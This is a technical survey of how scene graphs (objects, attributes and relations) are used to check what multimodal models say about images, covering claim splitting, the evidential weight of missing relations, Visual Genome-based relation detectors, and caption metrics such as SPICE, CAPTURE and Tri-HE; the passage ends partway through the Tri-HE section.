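# Scene graphs and other structured representations as a check on what multimodal models say about images

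## What a scene graph is and how it can check a claim

A scene graph describes an image by listing the things it shows, the attributes of each thing, and the relations between pairs of things. Computer vision researchers took up the idea in 2015 as a way to search for pictures. Scene graphs have since also been used to check multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, because some of what these models say about images is false. If someone breaks a statement into things, attributes and relations, a person or a program can look up each one separately.

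Models still need this kind of checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But the prompts came in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when a family counted as passed only if the model got every variant right on every repeat. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text.

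Those numbers come from a selected set, since a seed prompt entered the test only if at least one of five calibration models had failed it. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) was even more selective. It kept questions that three annotators had all answered correctly, then dropped those that models had mastered. The best of eight models solved 65.6% of the remaining 2,876 questions within three tries, and none solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Neither study gives an error rate for ordinary photographs. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test reached 100% when given several tries, so they can do these tasks but don't do them consistently. A high average is therefore little help in judging whether a particular answer is wrong.

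### The graph

*Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs* (Johnson, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) gives the formal definition of a scene graph as a pair G = (O, E). O is a set of objects, each with a class (such as "coat") and a set of attributes (such as "red"). E is a set of directed edges of the form (object, relation, object). Each edge is called a triple, and its relation is called the predicate. The order of the objects matters because (dog, chasing, man) and (man, chasing, dog) describe different pictures.

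Johnson and colleagues add a grounding, which assigns each object in O to a box drawn on an image, because the definition alone doesn't link a graph to an actual image.

A photograph might show a woman in a red coat, holding an umbrella, beside a parked bicycle. Its scene graph has four entities (woman, coat, umbrella, bicycle), two attributes (the coat is red, the bicycle is parked) and three triples: (woman, wearing, coat), (woman, holding, umbrella) and (woman, beside, bicycle). Four bounding boxes, one around each entity, tie these nine items to the image. In computer graphics, the same term refers to a tree of shapes and transformations that a program uses to draw a scene.

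Johnson and colleagues wanted to improve image search, which then did badly on queries like "man holding fish and wearing hat on white boat", where the arrangement of objects matters as much as which objects are present. They hired crowd workers to list the objects, attributes and relations in 5,000 photographs and draw a box around every object, with three workers per image. Other workers verified the entries. The average image had 18.8 objects, 22.0 attributes and 22.5 relations.

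They then used graphs as search queries. For each candidate image, their program looked for the most probable way to assign the query's objects to boxes in the image. The probability depended on how well the contents of each box matched the object and its attributes, and on how well the relative position and size of two boxes fitted the relation between them. In 150 searches over 1,000 test images, the median rank of the correct image was 28 with objects alone, 17.5 with objects and attributes, and 14 with relations as well.

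For the query "sitting man on bench", the versions without relations returned, as their top result, a picture in which they had correctly located a man and a bench, but the man wasn't sitting on the bench. A search query of this kind is already a claim about an image, and the matching score measures how well the image supports it, so most of the later checking work builds on the same basic idea. One weak point of that work, locating objects, also appears here. Even the full model put only about 24% of objects on a box that overlapped the correct one by half or more, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

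### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose a multimodal model is given the photograph of the woman and the parked bicycle and outputs "a woman in a red coat rides a bicycle". This is a hallucination, a statement about an image that the image does not support.

Types of hallucination correspond to the parts of a scene graph, which are objects, attributes and relations. *HalLoc* (2025) defines an object hallucination as a thing that isn't there, an attribute hallucination as a wrong property of a single object (including something it does alone, like sleeping), and a relation hallucination as a wrong position or interaction between two objects. It doesn't count the attributes of an invented object as separate errors, so a model that invents a brown dog has made one error. In *Combating Multimodal LLM Hallucination via Bottom-Up Holistic Reasoning*, Wu, Fei and colleagues (2024) gave this correspondence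 as a reason to use scene graphs. They also complained that most attempts to correct models dealt with objects and attributes but overlooked relations.

In the bicycle sentence, for example, the image does contain a woman and a bicycle, and the coat is red, so a check based on an object detector would find no error.

*HalLoc* adds a further type for descriptions of the whole scene, and *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds one for events, such as a fabricated action. These types are harder to fit into a list of things and pairs.

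### Running the check

A text parser first splits the sentence into atomic claims, each asserting a single entity, attribute, count or relation. The parser may be a purpose-built program or a language model given instructions. The bicycle sentence yields six claims: there is a woman; there is a coat; there is a bicycle; the coat is red; the woman wears the coat; the woman rides the bicycle.

The prompt for this step in *IntroConformal* (2026) requires one fact per claim, names in place of pronouns, and no added inferences. It also requires the parser to remove hedges, so "she might be riding a bicycle" becomes "she is riding a bicycle", and a hedged claim gets the same score as a confident one. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) has a rule to keep a clause whole where splitting would distort it. Splitting "a woman rides a bicycle" into "a woman rides" and "there is a bicycle" would distort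 it, because both parts could be true of a picture in which she rides a horse past a bicycle.

Parsers split single captions into claims quite well. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's claims with human-written ones and found, for images, a coverage of 0.96 and an agreement of 0.92. When they removed the splitting step from their own checking system, its score for telling hallucinated claims about images from sound ones fell from 82.95 to 75.02. In *VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026), annotators reviewed 8,735 machine-split claims and judged 93.35% of them reasonable as written.

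Roy and colleagues also measured how much splitting helps by having the same models judge captions whole and then claim by claim. Splitting raised the average score over eight benchmarks by 3.6 to 5.1 points. For one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the effect varied widely by benchmark. Its score rose 20.8 points on Winoground, where competing captions use the same words in a different order, and 0.3 points on another benchmark, but fell 1.6 points on a third. This is roughly what one would expect if splitting helps mainly with identifying who is doing what to whom.

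Longer texts are harder to parse. In *DiscoSG* (2025), which deals with captions several sentences long, human raters found errors in 92.5% of the graphs from one small parser and in all of the graphs from another. A graph counts as wrong if it has even one bad item, so the share of bad items is presumably much lower. Still, anyone checking a paragraph can expect some of the apparent errors to be the parser's.

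Next, the check needs a graph to compare the claims with. People can write it by hand, as Johnson's crowd workers did and as others later did on a far larger scale for the Visual Genome dataset. A handwritten graph that is treated as correct is called a reference graph. Hand annotation is slow, and a photograph that a user has just uploaded won't have one. A scene graph generator, a model that produces a graph from an image, can be run on any image but makes its own mistakes.

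The other option is to run a text parser on a caption or a prompt. Schuster, Krishna and colleagues showed in *Generating Semantically Precise Scene Graphs from Textual Descriptions for Improved Image Retrieval* that a parser could build usable graphs from image descriptions. Such a graph is based only on the text, not on the image itself. If the text is a person's caption, the graph includes only what that person chose to mention. For example, if a photo shows a bicycle but its caption is "woman with an umbrella in the rain", the graph would not support a model's correct report of the bicycle. If the text is a prompt for an image generator, the graph describes what the picture should show and is used to check the picture.

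Some systems check each claim directly against the image, without a stored graph. In *VisExMEM*, an object detector called Grounding DINO proposes boxes for each claim, and a multimodal model then weighs "yes" against "no" using the boxes and the full image. Each claim gets a score between 0 and 1, and the caption's score is the average. It is better to read the separate scores, because five claims at 1 and one at 0 average to 0.83 even if the false claim is the caption's main point.

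With a graph in hand, the program matches. Each claim gets one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted, or not found. Neighbouring fields use the same three under other names. *Atomic Visual Entailment* has entailment, contradiction and neutral, and *MEVER* (2026), a system that verifies claims against texts and images, has support, refute and not enough information. For the bicycle sentence and the nine-item graph, the result looks like this:

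| Claim | Matching items in the graph | Verdict | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a woman | woman | supported | woman's box |
| There is a coat | coat | supported | coat's box |
| There is a bicycle | bicycle | supported | bicycle's box |
| The coat is red | coat: red | supported | coat's box |
| The woman wears the coat | (woman, wearing, coat) | supported | both boxes |
| The woman rides the bicycle | (woman, beside, bicycle); bicycle: parked | contradicted | both boxes |

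The last column is useful even when the verdict is wrong, because a person can look at two boxes and quickly check the claim. It doesn't help when a claimed object is absent, because there is no box to show.

The claim in the last row is harder to check because the graph has no entry for "not riding". Somebody has to supply the rule that a woman beside a parked bicycle is not riding it. *ReLIC-SGG* (Hosseini, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) organises predicates by three kinds of link: some are near-synonyms ("resting on", "supported by"), some entail others ("standing on" entails "on"), and some exclude each other ("in front of", "behind"). Word similarity alone won't find the exclusions, because language models tend to give opposites similar numerical representations, so the paper uses templates and hand-verified rules for those. A matcher without such rules would return "not found" for the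 riding claim, and one that counted loosely similar predicates as matches might even accept it.

The table also provides two scores for the whole statement. Precision is the share of stated items that are true, here 5 of 6. Recall is the share of true items that the statement includes, here 5 of the graph's 9, because the model left out the umbrella, the parked state, and the relations "holding" and "standing beside". A model can get high precision by saying very little, so precision should be reported with recall. Both scores count an item as true only if it is in the graph, so errors or gaps in the graph can make them wrong.

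### What a missing relation means

If we remove "parked" and "beside" from the graph, the claim that the woman rides the bicycle is no longer contradicted, only absent from the graph. Such gaps are realistic, since annotators often skip things.

People who build knowledge graphs, databases of facts in the form of triples, have had to answer this for a long time. As *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) sets out, the closed-world reading takes a missing triple to be false, while the open-world reading takes it to be unknown. The second is often the only sane choice: 71% of the people in Freebase, a large knowledge graph, had no place of birth on record, and they were all born somewhere. (Scene graph researchers also use "open world" in another sense. In *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025) it describes a test on objects and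 predicates that a model never met in training.)

Yang and colleagues' definition of hallucination sounds closed-world, because it counts an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim outside the set of everything one could correctly derive from the input. This works as a definition because the set is complete by construction. An actual scene graph may be incomplete, so using one in place of that set can cause correct claims to be counted as hallucinations.

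Actual graphs are far from complete. An image with 19 objects has 342 ordered pairs of objects, and Johnson's workers recorded 22.5 relations per image. Most of the other pairs also have some spatial relation, but no one would bother to write it down. Hosseini and colleagues point out that even when annotators label a pair, they usually record one or a few salient relations and omit others that are equally true. For example, they might record that a person is "on" a skateboard but not that the person is "standing on" it. *RelWitness* (2026), which builds graphs of three-dimensional scans, sorts unlabelled relations into true ones that annotators missed, reliably false ones, and ones that remain uncertain. Ownership is an example of an uncertain relation, since a scan may not show who owns the bicycle.

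So a missing relation is weak evidence, and it is possible to say how weak. Let r be the graph's recall for relations of this kind: the probability that a true relation appears in it. Let f be the false-detection rate, the probability that a false relation appears in it anyway. If the claim is true, the relation will be missing with probability 1 − r. If the claim is false, it will be missing with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the claim change by the ratio of the two:

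odds after = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

With r = 0.5 and f = 0.02, the factor is 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51. If the model is right about four relations in five, the odds before the check are 4 to 1. After a failed lookup they are about 2 to 1, so the probability that the woman is riding the bicycle falls from 80% to 67%. At these rates, if a program deleted every relation it couldn't find, two out of three deleted statements would be true.

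The closed-world reading is the special case r = 1, where the factor is zero and absence from the graph means the claim is false. The open-world reading leaves the odds unchanged, which is strictly right only when r = f and the graph carries no information. Real graphs fall in between, and how much a failed lookup lowers the odds depends mostly on recall. With r raised to 0.9, the same failed lookup lowers the claim's probability from 80% to 29%.

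Finding the relation in the graph is much stronger evidence than not finding it. Finding it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r / f, which is 25 at the original rates, and raises the claim's probability from 80% to 99%. Finding a relation that contradicts the claim is also strong evidence. Suppose the woman must be either riding the bicycle or standing beside it, and the same r and f apply to "beside". Then finding "beside" multiplies the odds that she is riding by f / r, or 0.04, and lowers the probability from 80% to 14%. This is a good reason to separate "contradicted" from "not found", which a true-or-false score does not do.

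The rate f should measure how often the graph contains the particular false relations that multimodal models assert, which are not a random sample of false relations. For example, a woman near a bicycle is often riding it. A graph generator that has learned this from its training images may well put "riding" in the graph when she is not, for the same reason that the multimodal model put it in the sentence. If f were 0.2 for such errors instead of 0.02, finding the relation in the graph would multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 2.5.

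Measuring f requires data that most scene graph datasets lack. When a generator outputs a relation that the annotators didn't list, the relation may be false, or it may be true and the annotators skipped it. Most datasets don't contain the information needed to tell which. *Haystack* (Lorenz, Barthel and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset with explicit negative annotations, which record that a given predicate does not hold between two objects. These labels let researchers count how often a generator outputs a relation known to be false.

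## Visual Genome and the relation detectors trained on it

Much of the research on scene graph generators uses one dataset, Visual Genome, or a much smaller version researchers made from it in 2017. A check that uses such a generator inherits the gaps in that dataset and the habits of the people who labelled it.

### How people wrote the graphs

In *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues describe 108,077 photographs with an average of 35 objects, 26 attributes and 21 relations each. More than 33,000 crowd workers annotated them over six months. Each worker drew three boxes on a photograph and wrote a short phrase about each one. Each later worker had to add phrases unlike the earlier ones, until the photograph had 50. Workers wrote phrases rather than graphs because those who wrote graphs directly tended to record easy relations such as (man, wearing, shirt) and skip what mattered in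 the picture.

Other workers then turned each phrase into a small graph. From "a man and a woman sit on a park bench along a river" they extracted four objects and three triples: (man, sits on, bench), (woman, sits on, bench) and (man, in front of, river). The image's scene graph is the union of these small graphs.

Even in this example, the woman is on the same bench, so she is presumably in front of the river too, but no triple records it. Voting couldn't fix such omissions, because workers only judged relations that someone had already written down. Three workers voted on each relation, and it entered the dataset if at least two judged it correct.

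Workers could use any words they liked, and they wrote 36,549 different predicates (Neau, *RelateAnything*, 2026). Most of these are far too rare to train a model on, so *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) kept only the 150 most frequent object classes and the 50 most frequent predicates. Most later work uses this subset, called VG150.

The cut left only about 11.5 objects and 6.2 relations per image. Xu and colleagues also had to clean the data by hand, and per image they corrected an average of 22 boxes or names, deleted 7.4 boxes and merged 5.4 duplicates. The shortened list of predicates still contains both "wearing" and "wears" but lacks "pushing", so a generator trained on it can't output the relation in an image of a woman pushing her bicycle.

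### From image to triples

Most generators work in stages. Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Motifs*, write the probability of a graph G given an image I as a product:

P(G | I) = P(B | I) × P(O | B, I) × P(R | B, O, I)

A detector proposes the boxes B. The next stage labels each box, which yields O. The last stage assigns every ordered pair of labelled boxes a predicate or "no relation", which yields R.

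The object labels thus help determine the predicate. The *Neural Motifs* network scores each predicate by adding a part computed from the image to a number that depends only on the two labels. For "woman" and "bicycle", a given predicate's number is the same in every photograph.

Going through all the pairs takes a lot of computation, since 98 boxes make about 9,500 ordered pairs. RelTR, which Cong, Yang and Rosenhahn published in 2023, avoids this step. It starts from a set of learned vectors, called queries, and turns each one into a complete triple, predicting the subject, predicate and object together. One system discussed later uses RelTR to correct models' answers.

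With either design, a relation can't appear in the graph unless the generator finds both of its objects, and many relations are lost this way. The model of Xu and colleagues recovered 44.75% of the annotated relations within 50 guesses per image when the test supplied the objects, 21.72% when the model had to name them, and 3.44% when it also had to find them.

Detectors have improved a lot since 2017, but they still limit the recall of relation models. Neau varied only a detector's confidence threshold and the number of boxes it could return. This changed the highest recall any relation model could reach on VG150 by 19 points. The best and worst published methods on one leaderboard for the same images were 4.3 points apart, so a comparison between two generators may mostly reflect how their developers set up the detector.

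### Recall@K and mean recall

The figures just given are Recall@K scores, the standard measure for generators. The generator ranks its triples by confidence, and Recall@K is the share of an image's annotated triples that appear among the top K, averaged over images. K is usually 20, 50 or 100. Mean recall is the same share calculated separately for each predicate and then averaged over predicates, so a rare predicate counts as much as a common one.

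The two scores can rank generators in opposite orders. Suppose annotators recorded ten relations in a photograph, eight with "on", one with "holding" and one with "riding".

| | "on" found | "holding" found | "riding" found | Recall@K | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 80% | 33% |
| Generator B | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 70% | 87.5% |

Generator A scores higher on Recall@K, although the only relation it found was "on". Generator B is better for checking whether a woman is riding a bicycle.

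Researchers use recall because the annotation is incomplete. Xu and colleagues found that only 1.6% of the possible pairs of objects were labeled. Precision would count a correct relation on an unlabeled pair as an error, while recall ignores it.

Recall also ignores false relations. With K at 50 and about six annotated relations per image, more than 40 of a generator's guesses can be wrong without lowering its score. Neau shows that one can conclude little about these extra guesses. On PSG, a later dataset with 56 predicates, 78% of the relations that one version of RelateAnything output were between pairs that annotators had left blank in both directions, and only 11% matched an annotated triple.

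The explicit negative labels in the Haystack dataset make it possible to separate the two cases. Neau scored one set of predictions on it in two ways, using average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when true relations rank above false ones. The score was 0.035 when every unlabelled pair counted as false, and 0.56 when only relations that an annotator had inspected and rejected counted as false. A low precision figure for a generator may therefore be due more to the annotation than to the generator.

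When a scene graph is used as a check, the generator's recall estimates r, the probability that a true relation appears in the graph. REACT++, a recent generator trained on VG150, has a recall of 28.9% and a mean recall of 13.2% on that dataset when it starts from the raw image, averaged over K = 50 and K = 100. If r is 0.3 and the false-detection rate f stays at 0.02, a failed lookup lowers the probability that a claim is true from 80% to only 74%. The true r is probably somewhat higher, because standard scoring counts synonyms as errors, but a relation's absence from such a graph is still very weak evidence that a model made it up.

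### Several right answers for one pair

Two people can describe the relation between the same two objects differently and both be right. Xu and colleagues note that the predicates "on" and "over" have nearly the same meaning, as do "hanging from" and "attached to". In one of their test images, the annotators wrote (man, has, hat) and the model predicted (man, wearing, hat). The prediction counts as a miss even though it is more informative than the label.

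The size of this effect depends on how the scorer treats synonyms. Neau tested RelateAnything on PSG with its full vocabulary of 19,103 predicates. Its Recall@50 was 13.6% when the words had to match exactly and 36.8% when synonyms counted. ROBIN-3B, a generator built on a multimodal model, scored 26.2% and 37.9% under the same two rules. Counting synonyms also reversed the order of the two systems on mean recall.

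The choice between strict and loose matching affects a lookup of a model's claim in the same way.

### Guessing from the labels

The relations in Visual Genome are also very unevenly distributed. Zellers and colleagues sorted those in the reduced dataset by type and found that half were geometric, such as "above" or "behind", and another 40.9% were possessive, such as "has" or "wearing". Only 8.7% described activities like carrying, eating or riding, although nearly half of the distinct predicates are of this type.

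They then measured how well a relation could be guessed from the labels of its two objects alone. The most common relation for the pair was right 70% of the time, and the five most common included the right one 97% of the time. They turned this into a baseline that runs an object detector, then gives every pair of labels its most common relation from the training data. This beat the best previous generator by an average of 3.6% in relative terms. Their own network, which uses the pair's appearance in the image, improved on the baseline by another 7.1%.

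The result still holds for newer models. On VG150, Neau found that a table of the most common relations picked the annotated predicate for 68.4% of related pairs, against 57.7% for a version of RelateAnything. The comparison favours the table, because it was given the correct object labels and RelateAnything was given none. When the scores were averaged over predicates, the model did better, with 35.1% against 18.9% for the table. So looking at the pixels helps mostly with the less common relations, which have little effect on Recall@K.

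A generator can also behave much like a lookup table without containing one. OvSGTR is an open-vocabulary generator, so it accepts predicate names outside a fixed list. Neau built a table of OvSGTR's most frequent answer for each pair of labels, and this table reproduced 88% to 90% of its predictions on VG150. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because people do wear clothes and cups do stand on tables. The same test gave 69% to 70% for RelateAnything, which never receives labels. The difference of about 20 points is a rough measure of how much more OvSGTR relies on the labels.

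Finding a relation in the graph multiplies the odds of a claim by r / f. A pure lookup table gives the same answer for "woman" and "bicycle" in every photograph, so r and f for that relation are equal, the ratio is 1, and finding "riding" in the graph is no evidence for the claim. Suppose instead that the generator gives the pair's most common relation in half of the photographs and uses the image to choose a relation in the rest. Then f is at least 0.5, and since r can't exceed 1, the ratio is at most 2. A claim that began at 80% can't rise above 89%, however accurate the generator is when it uses the image.

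The opposite error is also possible. If the woman is standing beside her bicycle and a model correctly reports this, a graph that contains "riding" will contradict the report. A generator of this kind is least reliable on unusual scenes, where a check would be most useful. Its overall recall is a poor measure of its reliability on those scenes, so one would need to test it on photographs where the usual relation for a pair of labels is false.

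### Open vocabularies

RelateAnything, released in September 2026, is meant to work without a fixed list of predicates or object labels. It takes an image, a set of boxes from any source, and a list of predicates that the user supplies as text. It computes a vector for each pair of boxes and compares it with a vector for each predicate. Because it never receives object labels, it can't look up the usual relation for "woman" and "bicycle", though it may still recognise the two objects from their pixels.

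With thousands of predicates, many unlabelled ones are also true. If the annotation is "riding", for example, "sitting on" usually holds as well. Neau's training procedure therefore estimates the probability P(q | p) that predicate q also holds when the annotator wrote p, and weights q as a wrong answer by 1 − P(q | p). "Sitting on" then carries almost no weight as a wrong answer when the label is "riding", while opposites such as "above" and "below" keep their full weight.

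The other difficulty was that the text vectors for opposite relations were too similar. In Neau's original encoder, "above" and "below" had a similarity of 0.95 and "left" and "right" had 0.99, while synonyms averaged 0.96. An image model trained to match such vectors cannot reliably tell above from below. Neau trained a replacement encoder that lowered the average similarity of opposites from 0.92 to 0.09, while synonyms averaged 0.71.

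The gains are largest for rare relations. Given correct boxes on VG150, RelateAnything had a Recall@50 of 53.3% and a mean recall of 28.2%, compared with 39.9% and 10.4% for OvSGTR. OvSGTR scored zero on the rarest group of predicates. RelateAnything also did better when tested with Haystack's explicit negatives, with a mean average precision of 72.6% compared with 52.1% for OvSGTR.

RelateAnything is still not accurate enough for its graphs to be treated as correct. Neau showed a multimodal model each system's top relations, about ten per image, and asked whether each was true. The model accepted 4.07 per image from RelateAnything and 4.33 from OvSGTR, less than half in both cases. For one street photograph, RelateAnything's list included (sky, in front of, tree) and (tree, standing on, sky). OvSGTR had a slightly higher acceptance rate partly because 66% of its relations were "on", which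 is often true but rarely informative.

Spatial relations are another weak point. SpatialSense tests them with equal numbers of true and false spatial claims, which people chose to be hard to guess. RelateAnything got 62.5% right and OvSGTR 59.0%. An older baseline, given the positions of the bounding boxes but not the image, scored 68.8%.

The training data could also make the check less independent of the model being tested. A multimodal model wrote most of RelateAnything's 4.3 million training relations, and a program then rejected 11.3% of the model's proposals because the positions of the boxes ruled them out. That program can't test a relation like "looking at", and no one has measured by hand how many of the remaining relations are true. If the model being tested tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the training data, the check may miss them.

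### Asking again, and removing the evidence

Another remedy is to keep an imperfect generator and have a second model confirm each relation. Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* to build reference graphs for a benchmark of models that both interpret and generate images. Their generator, trained on COCO photographs, proposes relations, and a program drops those with low scores. For each remaining relation, a large multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-235B, gets the image with a red box around the subject and a blue box around the object, and the relation stays in the graph only if the model answers yes.

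Five computer science students rated a sample of the finished graphs, giving each item 0 to 5 points. The relations received 95.17% of the possible points. This is encouraging, but it is an average rating, not the share of relations that were correct. Wang and colleagues also don't report a rating for the graphs before confirmation, so it's unclear how much that step improved them. Confirmation can only remove relations, so it can't recover those the generator missed, and the generator's mean recall was 39% at K = 50.

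Confirmation helps less when the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the generator has r = 0.5 and f = 0.2 for the tempting error, a ratio of 2.5, and the confirming model accepts 90% of true relations and 20% of false ones. The 20% is realistic, because the judging model in Neau's experiment accepted about that share of relations after Neau had swapped in a wrong predicate, though a few of those may have been true by chance. If the errors are independent, r becomes 0.45, f becomes 0.04, and the ratio rises to about 11. If the confirming model instead accepts every false relation that the generator proposes, f stays at 0.2 and the ratio falls slightly, to 2.25. Marked boxes help the model find the right pair, but they don't stop it from assuming that a woman near a bicycle is riding it.

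Guang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE-SGG*, propose a more direct way to detect such assumptions. Their example is a generator that outputs (cup, on, table) because cups are usually on tables, when in fact a person is holding the cup. They alter the evidence for the relation and compute its score again. If the score depends on what the image shows, it should drop when the evidence is gone and stay about the same when only the background changes. With s for the original score, s⁻ for the score without the evidence and s⁰ for the score with a changed background, they compute

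q = softplus(s − s⁻) − λ |s − s⁰|

where softplus is a smooth function that grows with its argument, and λ sets the penalty for reacting to irrelevant changes. A multiple of q is then added to s.

The test is informative only if both objects remain recognisable while the specific evidence for the relation disappears, such as the contact between the cup and the table. Hiding the whole table would stop even a pure lookup table from outputting (cup, on, table), because the label "table" would be gone. Guang and colleagues vary the alteration by type of relation, for instance by disturbing contact and relative height for "on", and depth order for "in front of".

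Neau ran a cruder test of this kind on RelateAnything by keeping the boxes and replacing the image's visual features with those of a different image. On VG150, the share of related pairs with the right predicate fell from 57.7% to about 25%, a relative drop of 57.5%. The model therefore uses the visual features, but it still gave the annotated predicate for roughly a quarter of the pairs when those features came from the wrong image.

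## SPICE, Tri-HE and PROVE: comparing captions and answers with a reference graph

A benchmark doesn't need a scene graph generator, because its makers pick the images in advance. People can describe each image once, and a program can compare every model's output with that description. This avoids relying on a generator's predictions, but the score depends on what the describers happened to write down.

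### SPICE

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to image captions. Most caption scores at the time counted the word sequences that a caption shared with human-written ones. Such a score rates "a young girl standing on top of a tennis court" as similar to "a giraffe standing on top of a green field", because they share five words in a row.

SPICE compares graphs instead. A parser turns the caption under test into a scene graph, does the same with the human captions of the image (the references), and merges the reference graphs into one. Each graph then becomes a set of tuples: (bicycle) for an object, (coat, red) for an attribute, (woman, beside, bicycle) for a relation. If the caption has C tuples, the references have S, and M of them match, then

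P = M / C, R = M / S, SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, R is recall, and their combination is the F1 score, which is high only when both are high. The calculation doesn't use the image. Two tuples match if all their words are the same, ignoring endings, or are synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, so a tuple with one wrong element gets no credit.

Suppose the photograph of the woman and the parked bicycle has one reference caption, "a woman in a red coat beside a parked bicycle". It yields seven tuples: three objects, two attributes, and the relations (woman, in, coat) and (woman, beside, bicycle). Two captions would score as follows:

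| Caption | Tuples | Matched | Precision | Recall | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a woman in a red coat rides a bike" | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| "a woman holding an umbrella beside a bike" | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The first caption gets the main point wrong, but only one of its tuples, (woman, ride, bike), fails to match the reference. The second caption is entirely true, since the woman in the photograph does hold an umbrella. It scores lower partly because it leaves out the coat, and partly because the reference doesn't mention the umbrella, so two true tuples count as errors.

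Anderson and colleagues compared SPICE with people's ratings of 15 captioning systems, plus a set of human captions, from a 2015 contest. SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. The correlations for METEOR and CIDEr, two scores based on word sequences, were 0.53 and 0.43. On single captions, SPICE was barely better than CIDEr. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.45 and CIDEr's was 0.44, while the correlation between human raters was 0.73. SPICE was therefore good at ranking systems over a thousand images, but not at judging whether a particular caption was right.

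Its absolute values are also hard to interpret. Even human captions scored only 0.074 in the contest, and the best system scored 0.064. Each test image had 40 reference captions, so the merged graph presumably held far more tuples than one caption could cover. The breakdown by type of tuple was more informative. On tuples that contain a number, human captions scored 0.095, the best system 0.033, and most systems close to zero, which suggests that most systems couldn't count.

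Parser errors can give a correct caption a low score. The survey *Video Description* (2018) gives the example of "white dog swimming through river", where a parser might mistake "swimming" for an object and "dog" for an attribute. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) illustrates a similar failure. SPICE also ignores fluency, so a system could game it with strings of well-chosen fragments, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledged.

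*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, a simpler score that considers only objects. It measures the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image and the share of sentences that mention at least one such object.

### Scoring longer captions

Multimodal models often write captions of a hundred words or more, and SPICE's parser and matching rules work poorly on them. *Benchmarking and Improving Detail Image Caption* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a successor called CAPTURE. It splits the caption into sentences and parses each with a small language model instead of hand-written rules. It discards 317 nouns, such as "foreground", that don't name a visible thing. It then matches identical words, followed by WordNet synonyms. For whatever remains, it uses a sentence-embedding model to turn the phrases into vectors and score their similarity between 0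 and 1. The final score weights the F1 scores for objects, attributes and relations 5:5:2.

Dong and colleagues found that CAPTURE agreed with expert ratings better than SPICE and the other scores they tried, but the "expert" ratings for the larger of their two test sets came from GPT-4. In a separate comparison, *Painting with Words* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.35 between CAPTURE and human ratings.

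CAPTURE compares attributes without regard to the objects they belong to, which is likely a weakness. Lu, Wu and colleagues pointed this out in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (2024) and measured the effect in its 2025 supplement. They wrote 50 pairs of captions, each with a good version and a bad one in which attributes or roles were swapped. In one pair, a blue refrigerator and a white cabinet became a white refrigerator and a blue cabinet. CAPTURE's method gave the good captions an average of 83.15 and the bad ones 82.83. SPICE should do better on swapped colours because its attribute tuples include the object, but it is less tolerant of different wordings than CAPTURE.

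Lu and colleagues' own benchmark, CompreCap, keeps that structure. Annotators outlined and labelled the objects in 560 photographs, then tied each attribute to an object and gave each relation a direction. The outlined objects cover 95.8% of an image on average. To score a caption, a program gathers the sentences that mention each object, and the language model Llama 3 rates from 0 to 5 how well those sentences express the object's annotated attributes. Relations are scored the same way.

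Averaged per model, these scores had a correlation of 0.989 with human ratings. This is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only eleven averages (ten models and a set of human captions), and BLEU, an old word-sequence score, reached 0.867 on the same test. A comparison of two ways of scoring with Llama 3 is more persuasive. Llama 3 rated the human captions below those of most models when it compared whole captions with a whole reference description, but it put them first, as people did, when it scored them item by item.

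For relations, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *SC-Captioner*, replaced matching with question answering. They prepared five questions per image about relations and positions, and a language model tries to answer them from the caption alone. This avoids deciding whether two wordings of a relation are equivalent, but it only tests whether the caption contains certain facts, so a false relation goes unpenalized if no question covers it. *CapProbe* (2026) uses a dense set of questions about the full scene, which should leave fewer such gaps.

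### Tri-HE: judging answers triple by triple

People mostly ask multimodal models questions, and the answers mix description with inference. *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tri-HE, a benchmark for checking such answers. It has 1,226 questions about 300 images from GQA, a dataset whose scene graphs derive from Visual Genome. The questions require some reasoning, such as inferring the season from what people are wearing.

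GPT-4 extracts triples from a model's answer, and a judge then decides whether each one follows from the image's annotated graph. Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of judge.

Wu and colleagues call one of their judges an NLI judge, after natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. It keeps the graph triples whose similarity to the claim exceeds 0.5, or the three most similar if none does, and joins them into one text. If the score between this text and the claim is below 0.6, the claim counts as hallucinated. But the model they used, all-mpnet-base-v2, is a sentence-embedding model, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, not whether one follows from the other. The triple "woman beside bicycle" might therefore be enough to get the claim "woman riding bicycle" accepted. They set both thresholds by inspecting questions from ten images.

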